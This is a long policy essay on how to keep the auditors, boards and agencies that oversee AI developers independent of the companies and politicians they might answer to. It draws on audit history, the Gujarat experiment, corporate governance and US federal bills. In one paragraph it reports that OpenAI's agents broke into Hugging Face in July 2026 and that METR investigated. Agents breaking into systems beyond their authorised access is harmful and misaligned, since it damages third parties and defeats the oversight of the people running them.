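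In their dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon each feared something that Davidson and his colleagues describe. The Pentagon feared that a company could secretly shape how military software behaves, and Anthropic feared that the government would use its software for surveillance of Americans or for weapons that need no human consent. An overseer inside the Pentagon would have strong reason to look for the first problem and much less reason to look for the second.

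## Overseers chosen by the companies they oversee

Private auditors are rarely as independent of the companies they examine as a Pentagon test office is of the contractors whose software it examines. The office may share the armed forces' interests, but the contractors don't hire its staff. A company usually picks its own auditor, pays the bill and can hire someone else the following year, so the company is the appointing authority.

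### Why auditors worry about losing clients

An auditor faces much the same choice as an official who could lose her job. Suppose a client pays $2 million a year and would otherwise stay for another five years. If a critical report carries a 30 per cent chance of losing that client, the auditor's expected loss is $3 million. If the client also buys $2 million of consulting a year from the auditor, the expected loss doubles to $6 million.

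Auditors have a reason to be strict, because nobody values the approval of an auditor known to approve everything. But they lose their reputation only if somebody finds out they were too lenient, whereas being too strict loses them the client immediately.

Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year. Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have survived losing them, but they mattered far more to the partners in Houston who handled the account.

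Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors, rather than the executives, now hires, pays and dismisses the auditor. The auditor can't sell that client most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge has to step down from the audit after five years. The Act also created the audit board at issue in *Free Enterprise Fund*. The board inspects audit firms, can fine or ban them, and is funded by a levy on companies and brokers.

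The company still chooses and pays its auditor, though. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former heads of the SEC wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it. In 2023 the audit board's inspectors concluded that in about 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions. Inspectors deliberately look at risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

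The accounting firm KPMG hired some of the audit board's staff and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and it paid a $50 million penalty for this in 2019. The SEC appoints the board's members. Jay Clayton replaced the entire board in 2017 when he ran the SEC, and later SEC leaders removed one chair in 2021 and pushed out another in 2025. Putting a public body above private auditors helps with the conflict of interest, but it creates another appointment that somebody can control.

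### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the client can no longer choose its auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate.

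But the factories hired and paid the auditors. Factories outside the reform reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

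- The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

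Back-checks at the other factories, which remained under the old system, showed that auditors often underreported pollution. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had placed 73 per cent just below the limit, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

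Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly five in every 100 readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories they hadn't been able to choose or bargain with. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues think this was because of how the regulator punished factories. It rarely threatened to close a factory slightly over a limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

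The estimate of the fall in pollution depends partly on several extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They also introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people checking them. The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300.

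### What would work for AI

The most useful result for AI is that the same firms behaved differently under different contracts. Hiring a respected evaluator doesn't solve the problem, because that evaluator can also need the next contract. A public body wouldn't have to repeat every test, since in Gujarat a one-in-five chance of a back-check was enough when combined with the other changes.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year and more wanting to join than the programme could use. Few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Suppose there are five. If two have recently advised the developer and another depends on money from its main rival, only two remain, and choosing randomly between them makes little difference. An evaluator may also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and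 colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years where getting to know a client is expensive.

A central fund would be easier to adapt to AI oversight. Developers could pay a levy, and a public body could use the money to hire evaluators. Whoever ran the fund would choose the evaluators, so developers would have a reason to try to influence who was appointed to run it.

Back-checks would be easier for AI in one way, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first evaluator tested, while waste water changes from day to day. They would be harder in another way. Both waste water teams measured pollutants with the same equipment, and the state had set a legal limit for each one, but two competent AI teams can disagree about how dangerous a model is because one is better at getting it to do harmful things. A bonus for matching the second team's result might then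 reward evaluators for using the same methods, even if both teams missed the danger.

The regulator also had to act on serious violations for honest reports to make factories cleaner. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the factories had their power or water cut off at least once. AI developers often face no penalty for a bad audit.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses AI auditors

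Even an evaluator that charges nothing may depend on the company it evaluates. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the non-profit evaluator METR investigated. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. METR couldn't easily have done the same work if OpenAI had refused access, though none of this shows that METR was lenient.

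In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could see problems during training that a developer might leave out of a finished report. They would also spend every day with the people they were checking, which is how cultural capture tends to happen. A company that can dismiss an evaluator without giving a reason keeps most of the control it has over an ordinary auditor. The promise would be much stronger if someone outside the company chose the evaluators and they could publish their findings without its permission.

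The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring list its four layers: internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both. No layer has an outsider choose the auditor, so the companies will presumably choose it themselves. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, so they could write the standards, pick the auditors who apply them and pay for the work. The Super Intelligence Force can encourage the companies to keep their promises, but the Accord gives it no legal power to compel them.

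The board committee resembles the audit committees that Sarbanes-Oxley requires. Its independence depends on who elects the directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, one of the signatories, so he can replace directors who oppose him. A director with no other ties to the company might pass a formal test of independence and still need his support to stay on the board.

California approved two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't examine their own work or assign anyone who had an important role in the same area at the client during the previous year. They can accept reasonable fees from the client. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register, but must first give it a chance to correct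 the violation.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends. The law requires the auditor to give its report to the client but not to the state. False reports were common in Gujarat even though the regulator received every report.

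The second law, SB 813, requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations can charge the company they assess market rates, but they can't make any payment depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the company can still hire a different organisation after an unfavourable one.

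Developers don't have to use these organisations, but they might because a court can consider the audit if someone sues over harm from their AI, although the audit won't decide the case. The agency must also consult working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, though the companies might all prefer an easy standard.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the relationship |
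|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | The factory, or the regulator by withdrawing the auditor's certificate |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Not the factory |
| US listed companies since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | Independent directors, or the audit board by banning the auditor |
| White House Accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Presumably the company |
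| California's AB 1405 | The company, from a state register | The company | The company, or the state by striking off the auditor |
| California's SB 813 | The company, if it wants a designated organisation | The company | The company, or the state by withdrawing the designation |

California's laws come closest to Gujarat's old system, because the state controls who may work as an auditor and the company chooses which one to hire. Still, AI auditors might behave better than Gujarat's did, since more journalists and researchers pay attention to their work.

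Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect, by requiring the developers it covers to have safety audits from 2028. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too. If developers can choose their auditors, a legal requirement could create a market for the cheapest and least demanding ones, because some companies will want only the certificate.

### OpenAI's board

Directors are supposed to oversee a company's executives, and their strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board tried to use that power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a business. Its directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote on them.

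More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also had a financial reason to want the company to recover, because they were due to sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion. Within five days the board agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

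Nobody had the legal power to dismiss those directors. They left because of the reversion outcome, Romer and Rosenthal's term for what happens if a proposal is rejected. If they had refused to leave, they might have been overseeing a company with hardly any staff.

It isn't clear that the board was defending safety when it dismissed Altman. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board to review the events concluded in 2024 that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. This review was another case of a company choosing who examined it. The old board had also explained its decision so poorly that employees had little reason to take its side.

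In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider its mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to block the change, but they agreed not to object in return for several commitments from OpenAI.

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about a quarter of the business's shares, but it kept the sole right to appoint the business's directors and can also remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and its chair can attend meetings of the business's board but can't be a member. Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of major changes to how the company is governed.

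These terms gave outsiders legal commitments to enforce, which they had largely lacked in 2023. But almost the same people sat on the foundation's and the business's boards when the agreement took effect, so most of the foundation's directors would have had to dismiss themselves to remove the business's directors. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, who weren't on the business's board. Two directors can raise concerns but can't outvote the rest. An agreement with an attorney general also can't stop employees from threatening to leave.

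### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gives power over its board to a group of people who own none of its shares. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trust elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

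Anthropic chose the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, including Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company, so an executive can't replace a trustee for voting against the company's wishes. Trustees also don't gain when the share price rises. But a group that picks its own members can keep choosing people who think like the ones the company first chose, and nobody outside the group can vote them out.

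The trustees and the company can agree to change the arrangement. Shareholders can also change it without the trustees' consent with a large enough supermajority, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power over the board. Anthropic's 2023 description didn't give the exact thresholds. If the threshold were 80 per cent, shareholders with just over a fifth of the votes could block such a change. The trust's independence would then depend on whether supporters of its purpose kept that many votes as the company sold more shares.

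There is a reasonable case for letting shareholders do this, since nobody had tried this structure at an AI company and trustees could turn out to be incompetent or obstructive. But investors are most likely to want the change when the trustees are costing them money, which may also be when the trustees are serving the trust's purpose. The trust hasn't faced a public fight like the one at OpenAI, so nobody knows whether its directors could dismiss a popular chief executive and keep their seats.

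### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments set the results they want, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would take away the licence of any firm that failed to meet its targets.

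Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a government and change their methods faster. Having several regulators would also weaken the appointment chokepoint, because a president or company that controlled the head of one would affect only that regulator's clients.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records a similar proposal in California. An early version of the bill would have let the attorney general license private organisations for three years at a time to certify AI models. If someone later sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from whoever granted it most easily. Legislators removed both the certification powers and the presumption.

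The main objection to letting developers choose their regulators is that there are too few developers. If six developers share three regulators equally, each regulator has two clients and loses half its income when one leaves. If there were 300 developers, each regulator would have 100 clients and lose only 1 per cent of its income when one left. A regulator with two clients would find it very hard to reject a model from either.

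Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would monitor the regulators. A developer might avoid a lenient regulator because it would have to find another if that one lost its licence. This works when the government can tell which regulators are lenient. In other fields it can count polluted rivers or car accidents, but a careless AI regulator may have the same record as a careful one for years, until a model causes a disaster.

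A government could instead assign developers to regulators, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. That would protect a strict regulator from losing clients, but it would remove most of the competition that is supposed to make private regulators better than public ones. As a compromise, it could let developers switch regulators only every few years.

The government could also repeat some of the private regulators' tests. In the United States, CAISI could do this if it had more staff. Whoever chose its director would then have some control over how strict the private regulators needed to be.

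## Rules that make oversight bodies harder to control

A legislature can write rules that make an oversight body harder to take over, but it first needs to know who could gain control of the body and how quickly.

### How to find a chokepoint

One way to assess how hard an oversight body is to control is to list who holds six powers over it: nominating its leaders, approving them, removing them, filling a vacancy, cutting the budget and blocking publication. The next step is to find the smallest number of actors who could replace enough leaders to control the body's decisions, and how long they would need. Two people count as one actor if one can dismiss the other at will. The president and the Commerce Secretary therefore count as one actor, although a secretary can still argue or resign.

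| | One director serving at will | Five-member board with for-cause protection |
|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | The department head | The president |
| Who approves | Nobody else | The Senate |
| Who removes | The department head, for any reason | The president, for listed reasons |
| Who fills a vacancy | The department head | Nobody, until the Senate confirms a successor |
| Who can cut the budget | Congress | Congress |
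| Who can block publication | The director or the department head | A majority of the board |
| Fewest actors who could replace the leadership | One | Two |
| Time they would need | None | Three years |

A department head can dismiss a director who serves at will and have an acting successor in place the same day. CAISI is roughly in this position.

On the board, suppose that one seat expires each year, starting a year from now, and that no current member agrees with the president. Three of the five members make a majority, so the president and a cooperative Senate need three years. If a majority takes *m* seats and one seat expires every *d* years, the wait is

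*T* = *m* × *d*

One of the seven seats on the Federal Reserve's board expires every two years, so replacing a majority of four takes eight years, or two presidential terms. On a five-member board, seats must expire more than 16 months apart to keep a majority of three from being replaced within one four-year presidential term. Members would then need terms of more than six years and eight months.

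The wait is often shorter in practice, because members resign early and some may already agree with the president. A president with two allies on the five-member board needs only one more seat for a majority. That could take one year or three, depending on whose terms end first.

If the members serve at will, the president can dismiss three of them on the same day rather than wait for vacancies. Where the Senate has to confirm their successors, he needs its help to get a new majority and redirect the board. But he can stop the board's work on his own if the dismissals leave it without a quorum, as they may until the Senate confirms new members.

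The count should be repeated for the budget and for publication, because someone who controls either may not need to replace anyone. White House officials reportedly halted CAISSI's assessments while its director stayed in his post. A board whose members are very hard to replace is still vulnerable if a department has to approve its reports.

### Selin's measure of independence

Jennifer Selin's *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015) uses a broader measure of independence than much earlier research. Researchers had often sorted American agencies into types, such as departments and independent commissions, or looked only at whether the law protected an agency's leaders from dismissal. Selin recorded 50 features of the legal structure of 321 federal agencies. Her statistical model treats independence as not directly observable and infers it from which features tend to occur together.

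The model placed each agency on two scales, one for limits on the appointment of its main decision makers and one for limits on political review of their decisions. An agency can be high on one scale and low on the other. For example, a commissioner might have a long fixed term and still need the White House to clear every draft rule.

The two scales help explain why a single safeguard rarely protects an agency. The first four powers in the table mostly concern its decision makers, while the powers over budget and publication mostly concern review. CAISSI would score low on both scales because no statute limits who can lead it or review its work.

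Selin measured what the law provided, which can differ from what happens in practice. *Slaughter* left the FTC's protection from dismissal without effect, though the statute's text didn't change. Independent commissions' longstanding exemption from White House review of their rules was also weaker than it looked, because it came from presidents' own orders. Trump ended most of it with another order in February 2025.

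### Safeguards and how politicians get round them

Giving several authorities a share of the appointments prevents any one of them from choosing a majority. Italy's president, parliament and senior judges each choose five of the 15 members of its constitutional court. The method is harder to use in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that congressional leaders can't appoint members of a commission that enforces the law. Congress can still divide appointments among department heads, but this adds little protection if the president can dismiss all of those department heads.

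Staggered terms prevent a new government from replacing everyone at once. A government can get around staggered terms by dismissing members or by enlarging the body. In 1990 Argentina's President Carlos Menem had Congress expand the Supreme Court from five judges to nine, and he filled the new seats with allies. A statute that fixes the number of seats slows this down, but a friendly legislature can amend it.

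Limits on how many board members can belong to one party are supposed to keep critics of the president on the board, but they usually don't require the president to fill the other party's seats. They have more force when a decision also needs votes from both parties. No more than three of the Federal Election Commission's six members may belong to one party, and it needs four votes to open an investigation. But this lets three members block any case, which helps whoever the commission would have investigated.

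Qualification rules exclude obvious cronies. After the government's poor response to Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have experience in emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership. President Bush signed the law but objected that it excluded too many people. In 2025 the Trump administration put David Richardson, who had no background in managing natural disasters, temporarily in charge of the agency. A qualification rule therefore needs to cover temporary heads too.

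Congress has tried to limit who can serve as an acting head. A 2022 law generally requires an acting inspector general to be the deputy or another senior official from an inspector general's office. This stops a president from quickly bringing in a loyalist, unless he has already replaced the deputy. The law on the consumer finance agency made its deputy director the acting head whenever the director was absent, but in 2017 Trump named his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, instead. A judge let Mulvaney stay because the Vacancies Act also appeared to apply. To avoid that argument, a statute should state that its own rule of succession is the only one.

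Separate funding protects an agency from a legislature that wants to cut its budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But the bureau's director decides how much to request, and in early 2018 its acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested nothing for the next quarter. Congress also cut the limit by almost half in 2025, so this kind of funding still depends on majority support in Congress.

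A duty to publish makes it harder to hide a finding. Since 1990 American law has required the government to assess the effects of climate change at least every four years. When the Bush administration missed a deadline, environmental groups sued, and in 2007 a judge ordered it to produce the assessment. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the scientists working on the assessment then in progress. Courts can order a government to publish a report more easily than they can ensure that the report is good. A law could at least require an AI testing body to publish a list of the models it had tested, so that outsiders would notice a missing report.

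Requiring notice before a removal gives legislators time to object and the official time to finish a report. Trump gave no notice when he dismissed the inspectors general, and the court did not reinstate them. Congress could strengthen the requirement by denying a salary to the successor of any official removed without notice. A court might now see that penalty as an unlawful limit on the president, but it is more likely to survive than for-cause protection because the president could still dismiss anyone he wants.

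### What Congress can still do after *Slaughter*

Congress can still limit what a new leader is able to change, even where it can't protect the old one from dismissal.

A statute could make an oversight body harder to control by replacing its discretion with duties. It might require a testing centre to evaluate every model above a certain size and publish the results within 90 days. If the director didn't, a judge could order it, because US law lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this power to specific actions that the law requires. A judge could therefore enforce a duty to publish results within 90 days, but not a general duty to protect the public from dangerous AI.

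The main doubt is who could sue. A plaintiff has to show a concrete injury, and it isn't clear how an unpublished test injures any particular person. The Supreme Court accepted in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that voters can be injured when they don't get information the law entitles them to, but it has since become stricter about such injuries. Judges also rarely review a decision not to enforce a law, so this approach suits testing and publication better than fines.

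Congress could also let judges make the most important decisions. Ordinary federal judges hold office for life, so a president can't dismiss one for refusing or agreeing to suspend a model. But judges can decide only cases that somebody brings. If only the Commerce Department can ask for a suspension, whoever controls the department can prevent one by never asking. Congress could let other people ask too, though some judges doubt that private parties can enforce federal law on the government's behalf. Courts also need a legal standard to apply, so Congress would have to decide how much danger justifies a suspension.

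Congress could also put a testing body in the legislative branch. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office and serves a 15-year term. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove can't carry out the law, so a legislative AI body could test models and publish its findings but couldn't fine a company or stop a release. It would also need a statute giving it access to private models. Congress would then become the chokepoint, since it could close the body by ending its funding, as a new Republican majority did in 1995 to the Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972. The boundaries of the legislative branch are also in dispute, since Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress in 2025.

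The president cannot remove state regulators. Voters in most states elect their attorney general separately from the governor, which adds another independent official. The main risk is that Congress overrides state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to override state laws on AI development for three years. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake". Companies reply that different rules in each state are expensive to follow.

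### Who would decide under the federal bills

Several proposals before Congress would create new powers over AI, and they differ a good deal in who would hold them.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | If nobody acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act | Nobody directly, though the Attorney General could seek fines | The developer can release it | Introduced in July 2026 |
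| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | The developer can release it | Introduced in July 2026; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The statute, until a new agency exists | Advanced development stays paused | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Draft that Anthropic has promoted | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The developer can release it | Draft, reported in October 2026 |

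The U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, appears to spread appointments most widely. It would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST to develop tests and good practice. The heads of NIST, CISA and the NSA and the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury would each choose one or more members. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI developers. Members would serve up to three years and could serve a second term. The board would elect its own chair. If a member left early, the chair would propose a replacement, and a majority of the board would have to approve the choice.

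The five officials count as a single actor under the counting rule because the president can dismiss all of them. The bill also sets no maximum number of members, so a Commerce Secretary who disliked the board's majority could try to add members until it changed. The secrecy rules provide another way to remove members. Within 60 days of a member's appointment, the Secretary must decide whether to restrict that person's access to classified information, and anyone restricted must leave the board. The Senate bill does not require the Secretary to give a reason.

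Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The director of NIST would report violations to the Attorney General, so two more officials whom the president can dismiss would decide whether developers were fined.

PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists the bill as introduced. Warner also sought an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, but a Republican objection blocked that bill on 29 September. He has promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Senate's fast-track procedure requires unanimous consent, so one senator can block its use.

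The FRONTIER Act is more detailed and gives one person more power. Obernolte introduced it with Trahan on 23 July, and it went to two House committees (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill doesn't require a Senate vote, so the Vacancies Act's time limits on acting heads wouldn't apply.

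The Under Secretary would write the rules for developers' safety plans and license the private organisations that assess the largest developers. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies it covers. An Under Secretary who favoured the industry could therefore exempt some developers, and a stricter successor couldn't use the same power to cover new ones. Any increase would need public comment and would take effect at least 180 days later, which gives opponents time to challenge it.

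Only the Secretary could stop a model, through an emergency order suspending or restricting its development, release or internal use. The Secretary would have to find an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. Giving one person this power would allow a fast response in an emergency, and voters would know whom to blame. But it would also make the Secretary's post a chokepoint, since the Secretary could ignore a real danger or use a weak case against a company the president disliked. The bill does require written reasons, which would help a court spot a pretext.

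Other parts of the FRONTIER Act spread information more widely. A private assessor would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, and the developer would have to publish a version with sensitive details removed. An assessor who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. State attorneys general could request reports and sue over violations, so enforcement wouldn't depend solely on the Secretary.

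But the US Attorney General could block those state suits. Once the federal government sued a defendant over a violation, no state could sue that defendant over the same violation, and any existing state case would pause. An Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could file a suit and pursue it weakly. A state could resume its case only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits.

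Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which would leave in place more state regulators who don't depend on the president.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A president who wanted development to continue would have a reason to set up the agency quickly, whereas under the other proposals a president who wants less oversight gains from leaving posts empty. That president would have just as much reason to fill the agency with people who would approve everything, so its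 appointment rules would matter even more. Opponents of AI might try to keep the agency from opening.

The draft bill reported in October would give a court the final decision on halting a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relies on a copy that Politico obtained, reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, and that no other agency could stop a model's development or use on its own. Independent evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would also override some state rules on audits and incident reports.

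Anthropic told Reuters that the draft reflected proposals it had made earlier in the year, according to Mehr News Agency. The company has an interest in making a halt harder, but an administration has also used its powers against it, which gives some weight to its argument for involving a judge. A judge would make it harder to punish a developer for political reasons. The draft does much less to prevent a department from being too lenient with a developer, because the judge can't act until the department asks and the states would lose some of their own rules.

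Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a broader bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

None of these proposals is likely to become law before the current Congress ends in early January, after which their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Senate Democrats have promised comprehensive legislation. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Democrats who don't trust this administration have a reason to scrutinize how much power each bill gives the Commerce Secretary,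 but the president may be less willing to sign a version that reduces that power.

### The case against insulation

A body that is hard to take over is also hard to correct. If a board with for-cause protection starts serving the industry, a reforming president needs the same three years to replace its majority. Voters can't remove its members and may not know who they are.

Rules that reduce politicians' influence over an oversight body may also increase the influence of its members' profession. Suppose a law requires every member of an AI board to have technical expertise, a committee of researchers shortlists candidates, and the board fills its own vacancies. The members might come to share the same assumptions about which dangers are serious and which tests are worth running, even if no company paid them. They could underestimate or overestimate the risks of AI, and the board would have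 few outsiders to notice.

For about 30 years from the late 1970s, British doctors elected a majority of the General Medical Council, which decides who may practise medicine. In 2004, a public inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered about 250 patients, criticised the council for putting doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety. The government responded by ending the elections and giving half the seats to people who weren't doctors, without letting ministers dismiss members at will.

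That reform supports the main reply to the objection, which is that politicians aren't the only people who can hold a regulator to account. Courts can review its decisions, legislators can question its members, and outsiders can check its published work. At-will removal doesn't guarantee accountability to the public, because an official who fears dismissal answers first to one person, often in private.

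Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should insulate an agency from political control only if they can give it a clear goal that the public can monitor. An inflation target meets that test, but an instruction to keep AI acceptably safe doesn't, because people disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for the benefits. Elected politicians have a better claim to settle that disagreement than a board of engineers.

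Testing a model and publishing the result comes closer to meeting Tucker's condition. A legislature could therefore protect the testers as far as the law allows and leave the decision to halt a model with an elected government. The government would have to give its reasons in public, including when a minister ignored a warning. The testers would still have some political power because they would choose which dangers to look for. The legislature would therefore need to be able to add tests.
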